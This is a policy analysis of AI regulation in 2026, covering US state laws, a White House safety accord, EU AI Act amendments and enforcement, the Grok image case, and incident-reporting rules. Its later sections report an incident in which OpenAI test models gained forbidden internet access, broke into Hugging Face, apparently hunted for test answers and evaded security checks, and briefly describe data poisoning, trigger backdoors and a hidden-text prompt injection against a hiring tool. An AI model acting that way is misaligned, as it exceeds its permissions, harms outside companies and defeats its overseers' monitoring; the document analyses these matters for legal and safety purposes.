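Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. In September 2026, CBS News reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Writing after Democratic gains in the November elections, Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). For now, developers must obey the state laws unless a court blocks them.

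### The White House Accord

The federal government has meanwhile relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

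- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The Accord had no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

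The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Stan notes that it sets no deadline for finishing audits, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet every dated commitment without an audit ever being completed. Auditors are meant to be independent, but the Accord does not define how to measure independence, whereas the EU's Code prohibits financial dependence on the company. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the Accord does not require anyone to share the report with the public or the government.

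On paper, the Accord still goes further than SB 53 in one respect, since companies promise an annual outside audit under it and SB 53 does not require outside evaluators. That promise could gain some legal force through SB 53, because California could fine a company that wrote it into its published framework and then skipped the audit. A company that wants to stay free to skip audits will presumably leave the promise out.

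The signatories disagree about how much they have done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to the Accord's text, lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law. That would make the December deadlines more useful, because Congress could see which companies met them before deciding what to require.

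### One national rule or many state ones?

Supporters of a national rule can point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California required a safeguard during training, people in Texas would get it too, though they have no vote in California. Federal agencies also know things about biological weapons and foreign hackers that no state office does. Each extra state law also adds definitions and filings, which are a nuisance for large companies and could seriously burden small ones.

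Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI law "into a federal ceiling". He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

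The complaint that AI laws form a patchwork is weak for frontier models. New York rewrote its law to match California's without a federal order, and both laws exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. The complaint is stronger for AI used in everyday decisions, where an employer with staff in Denver, Los Angeles and New York City may have to apply three different tests to the same hiring tool. But the June draft would do little for that employer, because it would override laws on developing models but not laws on using them.

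A reasonable argument for dividing the work that way is that training affects everyone, while a hiring decision affects people in a particular place. A federal law at least as strict as SB 53 would probably be better than several state copies of it, mainly because federal agencies know more about weapons. Overriding state laws without passing such a law would leave only the Accord, which nobody can enforce.

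Even a good federal law would need a clear line between development and use, which is hard to draw. Requiring a hiring tool's vendor to train it on representative data plainly regulates development, and requiring employers to notify applicants regulates use. But a state ban on employers using any tool its vendor had not tested for bias would formally regulate use and mainly affect how vendors develop their tools.

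## From November 2025: the EU postpones, simplifies and starts to enforce

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two sets of amendments to the EU's digital laws, one to the AI Act and the other to the GDPR and several laws on data and cybersecurity. The Commission hoped that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. Lawmakers adopted the first proposal in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and are still negotiating the second.

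### The evidence that the laws overlap too much

A month before the proposals, the Parliament's industry committee had published the study by Graux and colleagues. It compares the AI Act with eight other digital laws and the general framework for product safety. Besides the duplicate impact assessments under the GDPR, it describes these overlaps:

| Law | Where it overlaps with the AI Act | How far the problem goes |
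|---|---|---|
| Data Act, on access to data from connected products | An AI provider may also hold data that it has to share | The combined work is heaviest when a company tests AI in real conditions or sends data outside the EU |
| CRA | Both set cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems | Meeting the CRA can count as meeting the AI Act, but the two match only partly |
| NIS2 | Both require organisations to manage risks | The overlap is greatest in incident reports and the supervision of suppliers |
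| DSA | Both require platforms to be open about some uses of AI | The largest platforms may also owe two risk assessments |
| DMA | Its rules on data access could cover a gatekeeper's AI models | Small so far, because AI is not a separate category of service under the DMA |

Graux and colleagues think most of these duties are reasonable individually but cause problems when several apply to the same company. They expect small European firms to suffer more than multinationals, which is plausible because paperwork costs much the same whatever a company's size. If a second assessment cost €20,000, it would take 2% of the revenue of a firm that earns €1 million a year, but a negligible share of a multinational's.

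But nobody measured that burden. Graux and colleagues relied on legal analysis and a literature review, which can show that a hospital must report the same event twice, but not how long the second report takes. They also acknowledge that the AI Act was too new to evaluate its effects, and its high-risk duties did not yet apply. In its brief, the committee asked how overlaps "impede industry development", which assumes that they do.

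The Commission, which wrote the two proposals, estimated that they would save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs and about €5 billion in total by 2029. The estimate leaves out what people might lose if the rules protected them less.

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė looked at that other side in their February 2026 study for the Parliament's internal market committee. They read the proposals and the public reactions to them, and interviewed legal and policy experts. They separated changes that only remove duplicate work, such as better-matched templates, from changes to what the law protects. They put the proposed limits on GDPR access requests in the second group, along with wider permission to use sensitive data in AI.

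Most of the warnings about weaker protection in their study come from critics whose views the two researchers report, so the study is better evidence of what people feared than of what would happen. Their first recommendation, three months after the Commission published its proposals, was that the Parliament should demand a clearer justification for each major change, including who would save money and how much.

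### What the amended AI Act postpones

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission proposed to start the duties once standards and guidance were ready. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė warned that companies would struggle to plan unless they could predict when that would be, and lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

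The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's 16 June vote on the amendment. The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
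| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on synthetic content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new AI) in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The case for waiting is fairly strong. Without standards, every vendor of hiring tools would have had to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy was, and the authorities that could have checked its decision did not yet exist. The disadvantage is that job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for the bias checks and human oversight that the Act requires. Data protection and discrimination law still cover them.

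The exemption for older systems, which lasts until their design changes significantly, is harder to defend. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, one unit is enough to exempt the whole model. A vendor that sells a single copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to hundreds of employers in 2029 without meeting the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It would also have a reason not to improve the tool significantly, since that would end the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems sold to private companies have no such deadline.

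Software usually changes more often than a lift or a toy, so the exemption may not last long in practice, depending on how authorities interpret "significant".

### What it simplifies

Lawmakers moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. Suppose a factory robot uses AI to detect a worker's hand and stop its arm. Its manufacturer would have had to apply both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Now the Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, the manufacturer can use the AI Act's standards. If the Commission copies the requirements faithfully, the manufacturer should have only one law to follow and the robot should be just as safe.

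Other products stay under both laws, but the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where a product law already protects people at least as well. It must decide by August 2027 which duties and products qualify. For example, if medical device law already required the same risk management for an AI scanner, the manufacturer might not have to meet the AI Act's requirement too.

The amendment also lets the bank with the credit-scoring system copy passages from its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them there. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė would class this as removing duplication, because the bank still has to answer every question.

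Smaller companies get a shorter documentation form and lower maximum fines. The lower fines now extend to "small mid-caps", a category just above small and medium-sized firms. A small mid-cap that broke the high-risk rules used to face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum is now the lower of the two, so for a company with a turnover of €100 million it falls from €15 million to €3 million.

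The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and only encourage them to do so. Lawmakers kept a weaker duty, under which companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argues that the amendment weakened the AI Act before its main safeguards had started to apply. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the whole programme deregulation "sold as simplification" and says the evidence was thin and the process rushed. The criticism fits the delay and the exemption for older systems, but is less fair to the finished law as a whole, since lawmakers also added the bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material.

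### A bigger role for the AI Office

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models before the amendment. It now also has sole authority over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, made the underlying model, and over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model it runs on, so the AI Office supervises both. If a small vendor builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool. A national authority also supervises the employer that uses the tool, and would do so even if OpenAI had built it.

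The first group has exceptions where specialised regulators exist. National authorities keep responsibility for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for certain systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide. The bank's credit-scoring system therefore stays with its financial supervisor, even if the bank trained the model itself.

This arrangement should prevent 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot, but it also gives one office a great deal of work. Graux and colleagues had already questioned whether the AI Office could be independent while part of the Commission, and whether it would have enough resources without a protected budget. Under the amendment, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but the EU's ordinary budget procedure determines the amount.

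### The proposal that is still under negotiation

The second proposal, the Digital Omnibus on data law, would amend the GDPR, NIS2, the Data Act and the EU's cookie rules. None of its changes are in force.

In October 2026, the Council of the EU announced a position that would keep the present definition of personal data. It would also allow companies to use sensitive data to develop and operate AI, with more safeguards than the Commission had proposed. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the member states support simpler handling of excessive requests and fewer duties to inform people where the risk is low. They rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU portal for incident reports and prefer one entry point in each country.

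Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, writes that the member states' position weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training. But the member states rejected the change with the widest reach by keeping the definition of personal data. Data outside that definition lose all GDPR protection.

Negotiations between the two institutions cannot start until the Parliament has a position. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks inside the Parliament have paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split. The federation lobbies for stronger simplification and has an interest in presenting the delay as a problem. But the Commission based its savings estimate on the assumption that lawmakers would adopt both proposals by early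 2027, which now looks unlikely for this one.

### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce model providers' duties. Its powers come from four articles of the AI Act, which build on one another.

If the AI Office suspects that a developer tested its model's hacking ability too lightly, it can use Article 91 to demand the developer's documentation, including test results, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It can talk informally with the company first.

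If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer must then give it access to the model through the developer's ordinary programming interface or other technical means, which can include access to the source code.

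Under Article 93, the office can then ask the developer to comply with its duties. If the evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the office can ask for safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for a deliberate or negligent breach. The same maximum applies to refusing to hand over documents, giving misleading answers, denying access to the model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide might prefer to say nothing.

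The office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. For a company that turns over €20 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day. When the office investigates a model, Articles 91 to 93 give it no comparable right to inspect premises, and Article 101 has no daily penalties. The difference is odd because the AI Act treats the most capable models as a danger to the whole EU market, while the systems the office supervises can include quite ordinary chatbots.

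### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. Requesting information is the mildest of those powers, and receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law. But the request starts a file, and a false answer can now lead to a fine.

The unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Code of Practice's drafters had called for 100 safety staff, although the two figures may not count quite the same jobs. If 15 companies have models with systemic risk, the unit has between two and three people for each company. That may be enough to read every report carefully, but it leaves little room for repeating the developers' tests, which can require specialists in biology or hacking and a lot of computing power.

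The office will therefore depend partly on complaints and reports from others. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the office about the model's provider. Anyone can complain about an AI system to the authority that supervises it, so a person who thinks a chatbot breaks the AI Act may be able to complain to the AI Office too. But the Act gives the public no formal right to complain about a model itself. Employees of AI companies can report problems through a confidential channel that the office opened in November 2025.

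National authorities can also refer a case to the AI Office if they have good reason to suspect a breach by a company it supervises. The office must either say within four months that it will act or explain within that time why it won't.

This system is weakest at national level. The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and some are still missing. The delay to the high-risk duties makes this less urgent, but the gap can still do harm because most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and many of its disclosure duties since August 2026. If an employer in a country without an authority used software to read its workers' emotions, which the Act generally forbids, the workers would have nobody to complain to under the Act. They could still go to their data protection authority, which has had its own powers since 2018.

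### Three laws and one chatbot: the Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into X, the social network in the same corporate group. Around the start of 2026, people used it on X to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. The Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA on 26 January, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February. The AI Act had no ban that clearly covered generating such images, and lawmakers added one that summer.

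| | DSA | GDPR | AI Act's new ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it against Grok on X | The Commission | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | The AI Office |
| Main question | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | Was it lawful to process these people's photographs in this way? | Does Grok have reasonable safeguards against such images? |
| Can it cover the images from January 2026? | Yes | Yes | No |
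| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |

The three questions can have different answers. X might have written a thorough risk assessment and still had no legal basis for processing a stranger's photograph. Grok might now refuse nearly every such request, which would satisfy the AI Act but not excuse what it produced in January.

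The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, and whether a general tool like Grok breaks it depends largely on the provider's safeguards. The recitals to the amendment mention several, including training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider must also respond when users find a way around these safeguards. It might therefore breach the ban by leaving a well-known workaround open for weeks, although a single successful workaround would not prove a breach.

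The ban also covers professional users who set out to make such images. The AI Act does not regulate personal use, so cases involving private individuals who make them for themselves are left to criminal law.

A good argument for having three laws here is that each covers something the others miss. The DSA covers the decision to offer an image tool to millions of people, the GDPR protects the person in the photograph, and the AI Act would apply to the same tool even without a social network attached. The argument against is that one company may have to defend much the same decisions three times and face cumulative fines. If its worldwide turnover were €1 billion, the three maximum fines would total €170 million.

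### When can the EU punish the same conduct twice?

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being tried or punished twice for the same offence, a rule lawyers call *ne bis in idem*. In *bpost*, a judgment of March 2022, the Court of Justice explained how the rule works when two regulators pursue the same company.

In 2011 the Belgian postal regulator fined bpost, the Belgian postal company, €2.3 million over a system of discounts that the regulator considered discriminatory. The Belgian competition authority then fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts. A court later annulled the postal regulator's decision. Bpost argued that the second case punished it again for the same thing.

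The Court first considered when the rule applies. There must be an earlier final decision on the merits, which can be one that clears the company, and a second case about the same facts, meaning the same events in the same place and period. The facts can be the same even if the conduct is classed as discrimination under one law and abuse under the other. The rule covers only penalties that are criminal in nature, but a large administrative fine meant to punish can count.

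Even then, a second case is sometimes lawful. The law must provide for both cases, and they must pursue different, complementary aims. Companies must be able to predict from clear rules that their conduct could lead to two cases. The authorities must coordinate and act within a fairly short time of each other. The combined penalties must not exceed what the seriousness of the conduct justifies.

In Grok's case, the first part of the test may already rule out much of the problem. If the Irish authority fined X for images from January 2026 and the AI Office later fined xAI for missing safeguards in 2027, the fines would cover different periods and probably different facts. The rule also bars a second case only against the same person. A fine on X's Irish company might not prevent one on xAI, although the companies would no doubt argue that the group was paying twice.

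The case would be harder if both authorities punished the same company for images that Grok made in the same month of 2027, because the facts would be nearly identical. The second fine could still be lawful, because the GDPR protects people's control over their data and the AI Act keeps unsafe systems off the market. If the company had a turnover of €1 billion, a final GDPR fine might be €40 million. The AI Office could in theory add €70 million, but it would first have to consider whether a total of €110 million was fair for what the company had done.

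The DSA and the AI Act are closer to each other, since authorities enforcing either law would examine how well the company guarded against foreseeable misuse. The company would therefore have a better chance of showing that a second case served no separate purpose. Under the recitals to the July amendment, authorities should take earlier final fines for the same conduct into account, which follows the last part of the *bpost* test. Member states must also respect the rule against double punishment where a breach of the new bans is also a crime.

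### Coordination without shared files

Authorities have to coordinate to pass the *bpost* test, and coordinating is difficult if they cannot share information. Under the amended AI Act, information that the AI Office collects with its powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", and officials need the company's consent to move information between DSA and AI Act cases.

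The limit is meant to let a company that hands over documents for one investigation know what they are for, and to stop one authority from using another's powers to get evidence it could not have obtained itself. But a company under investigation by two authorities could refuse to let them share its files, and then complain that they had failed to coordinate. A court might not be persuaded, but the authorities would have to spend time on the argument.

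The amendment does help national bodies that protect fundamental rights. They can now get AI Act documents through the authority that supervises the system, which must provide them without undue delay. The two must also assist each other. An equality body investigating a hiring tool, for instance, could ask for the vendor's bias tests. It is less clear how the duty to provide documents fits with the limit on what the AI Office collects.

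In July 2026 data protection authorities called for a legal basis for sharing information with other regulators. This modest change would probably reduce duplicate work more than several of the changes lawmakers have adopted. If the Irish authority had already established how Grok processes photographs, it could share its findings with the AI Office, which would not need to send the company the same questions. The law would have to specify what regulators may share and for what purpose, and let the company object before an authority used its documents against it in a second case.

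## July 2026: cybersecurity law and the reporting of one AI incident

Authorities can share information about an AI incident only if somebody reports it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell any regulator. Most incident-reporting duties come from security laws, which require different companies to protect different things.

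### Who has to secure what

Suppose a power company buys a hiring tool and runs it on its own computers. A small vendor built the tool on another developer's large language model. Four sets of security rules then apply to the three companies.

NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, covers the power company. The company must manage risks to its networks with measures such as backups, access controls and checks on suppliers. Under NIS2, the hiring tool is just one of many programs on those networks.

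The CRA, which regulates digital products, will bar the vendor from selling the tool with known exploitable flaws and require it to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Because hiring is a high-risk use, Article 15 of the AI Act will also require the vendor to make the tool resistant to attempts to change its behaviour or results. If the language model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

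NIS2 and Article 55 already apply, though several member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting NIS2 into national law. Most of the CRA will apply from December 2027, as will Article 15 for hiring tools.

Article 12 of the CRA is meant to save the vendor from proving cybersecurity compliance twice. The tool counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the product and the vendor's procedures for handling flaws meet the CRA's requirements, and if the vendor's CRA declaration shows that the tool reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. Because of that last condition, the vendor still has to deal with attacks specific to AI, though it saves some paperwork. The rule doesn't cover the rest of Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, so a tool that is very hard to hack could still fail because it misjudges applicants.

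The shortcut works only for products the CRA covers. If the vendor offered its tool purely as an online service, the CRA would generally not apply and the vendor would have to meet Article 15 directly. The bank that built a credit-scoring system for its own use would also have to meet Article 15 directly, because it never sells the system.

### Attacks that need no break-in

Article 15 lists several attacks that exploit how AI systems learn. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. For example, forty members of a fraud ring could each name the same invented employer on their loan applications, borrow €500 from a bank and repay it. If the bank then retrains its credit-scoring model on those loans, the model may learn that people with this employer always repay. The ring could then take out 40 loans of €20,000 and disappear with €800,000.

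An attacker can also poison a ready-made model that other companies download, such as by training it to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Other attacks use only the input. A job applicant could write "rank this candidate first" in white type on a white page. A recruiter would not see the instruction, but a language model might follow it. Article 15 also covers attacks that extract confidential information from a model.

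General cybersecurity law covers such attacks poorly. NIS2's broad duty to manage risk could include poisoned data, but the directive defines an incident as something that compromises data or services. The fraud ring took out real loans, and nobody altered the bank's records. Encryption and strong passwords would not have helped. The CRA addresses the problem more directly, because under one of its recitals makers of high-risk AI should consider data poisoning in their risk assessments.

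Article 15 fills much of this gap, but only for high-risk systems. It does not cover a shop's chatbot that follows hidden instructions on a web page, even if the chatbot can issue refunds.

### OpenAI's test and the intrusion

These rules all aim mainly to protect systems from outsiders, but in July 2026 the danger came from inside an AI company. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models gained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

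The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. For the test, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, citing OpenAI's technical findings, reports that the agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

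Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network. OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

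### Eight reporting duties

At least eight sets of rules in the EU and the United States require, or will soon require, reports of incidents that can involve AI. Most deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of the incident.

| Duty | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | The controller | The data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible |
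| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | The organisation that suffers it | The national cyber response team or authority | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| CRA, Article 14 | A flaw in a product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | The manufacturer | The national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
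| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | The provider of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model, including a serious cybersecurity breach | A company that has signed the safety chapter | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
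| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days at most; 10 for deaths, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | The frontier developer | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
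| RAISE Act (New York) | A critical safety incident | The frontier developer | The Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Only five of them were in force in July 2026 in a way that could matter here.

| Duty | In force in July 2026? | Did OpenAI have to report? | Did Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Probably not | Only if the models reached personal data |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Probably not | Probably |
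| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but without fines until 2 August | Disputed | No |
| Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Disputed, for the same reason | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Arguably not | No |
| CRA | No; reporting began on 11 September 2026 | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No; the high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No; it starts in January 2027 | No | No |

### What the victim had to report

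Hugging Face stores and runs AI models for its customers, so it probably counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. The intruders moved through several of its internal clusters (groups of connected servers) and collected credentials for them. They could have caused a great deal of disruption, which is enough to trigger the reporting duty even if they caused little. Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement, which is separate from reporting to a national cyber response team. It may have done both, since companies do not have to announce their NIS2 reports.

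Hugging Face's duty to report under the GDPR depends on whether the models read personal data. According to Elastic, a company that sells security software, the five customer datasets held solutions to hacking tests, which are not personal data. The status of the stolen credentials is less clear, because a login belonging to a particular user or employee can be personal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have ended between 16 and 18 July. On 16 July it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The GDPR lets a company in that position report what it knows and add the rest later.

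OpenAI was in a different position under both laws. Article 33 of the GDPR concerns breaches of data a company holds, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, its products or their availability. That also makes a NIS2 report unlikely. But a company may break data protection law by taking someone else's data, even if it has no breach of its own to report. In August, 15 US state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have violated "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*).

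Even if the CRA had applied, it might not have required either company to report, because its reporting duty falls on manufacturers. The models had exploited unknown flaws in several programs, including one made by a third company, which would have been the obvious one to report. Yet the CRA counts a flaw as "actively exploited" only if a "malicious actor" has used it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If neither OpenAI nor its models count as malicious, the manufacturer could argue that it has nothing to report, although the flaw is just as dangerous to its other customers. Regulators should rule out that argument before a manufacturer makes it.

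### Why California's law may not have applied

SB 53 covers unreleased frontier models, so the prototype's being internal did not exempt OpenAI from reporting. To avoid that duty, OpenAI could rely on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is identical in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum, so they did not apply because nobody was hurt.

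The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law, think the models may have deceived OpenAI but could also have been using every available means to finish a task. The condition about testing is arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the risk condition is the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with little financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

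Later evidence makes the deception condition easier to meet. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found in August that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The risk condition is still open to argument. A model's ability to break into a well-defended company without being told to seems to be reasonable evidence of a higher risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, but a developer that preferred not to report could argue otherwise.

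Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the definition. A developer often cannot know whether its model was being deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, until someone investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour that reveals advanced abilities or failed safeguards, even if it has harmed nobody. To reduce the burden, they suggest that a company could file a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency. NIS2 already works roughly this way.

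Reports under the state laws also often contain little more than a date and a brief summary. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident under unfair competition and nuisance law.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before their provider places them on the market or puts them into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the European think tank CEP, concludes that the July intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the prototype was unreleased and the test was internal, while the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. He calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

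Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue instead that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

GPT-5.6 Sol provides one way to reach that result. DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that Sol is available in Europe, so its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The transitional exemption does not cover GPT-5.6, because it is for models on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

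OpenAI could answer that Sol played a small part. In its August account, it attributes the main intrusion to the prototype and says that Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI could also argue that the tested version, which refused fewer requests, was not the one it sold, but this argument is weak. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model when its original provider trains it further, and the Code of Practice commits signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. If Sol's part in the intrusion was serious enough by itself, OpenAI probably had to report it.

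The prototype is a much harder case, and the dispute about it turns on three points:

The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that regulators would decide case by case. Recital 97 of the AI Act gives this some support. It treats a company's model as being on the market when the company builds it into a system that it offers to others. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes part of a company's commercial software might therefore count, but a research prototype that is only being tested probably would not.

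Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The escape fits that definition poorly, because OpenAI did not set out to try its prototype on Hugging Face.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. On this reading, the exemption protects the experiment but not an intrusion that results from it. The exemption's wording allows this reading but does not clearly require it.

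An exemption makes sense because a university that trains a model for a thesis should not have to follow the rules for a commercial product, and because developers need to test dangerous abilities somewhere. If they had to report every failed test, they might run fewer or easier tests. But these reasons do not justify staying silent after a test has harmed another company. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, so its own report could not have named OpenAI, and only OpenAI could supply that information.

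Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption reaches this far. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the duty first, through guidance, the Code or a separate mechanism. He compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. Guidance would be quicker than an amendment, but it could not bind a court that read the exemption broadly, so lawmakers would do better to clarify the duty in the Act itself.

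### How serious is "serious"?

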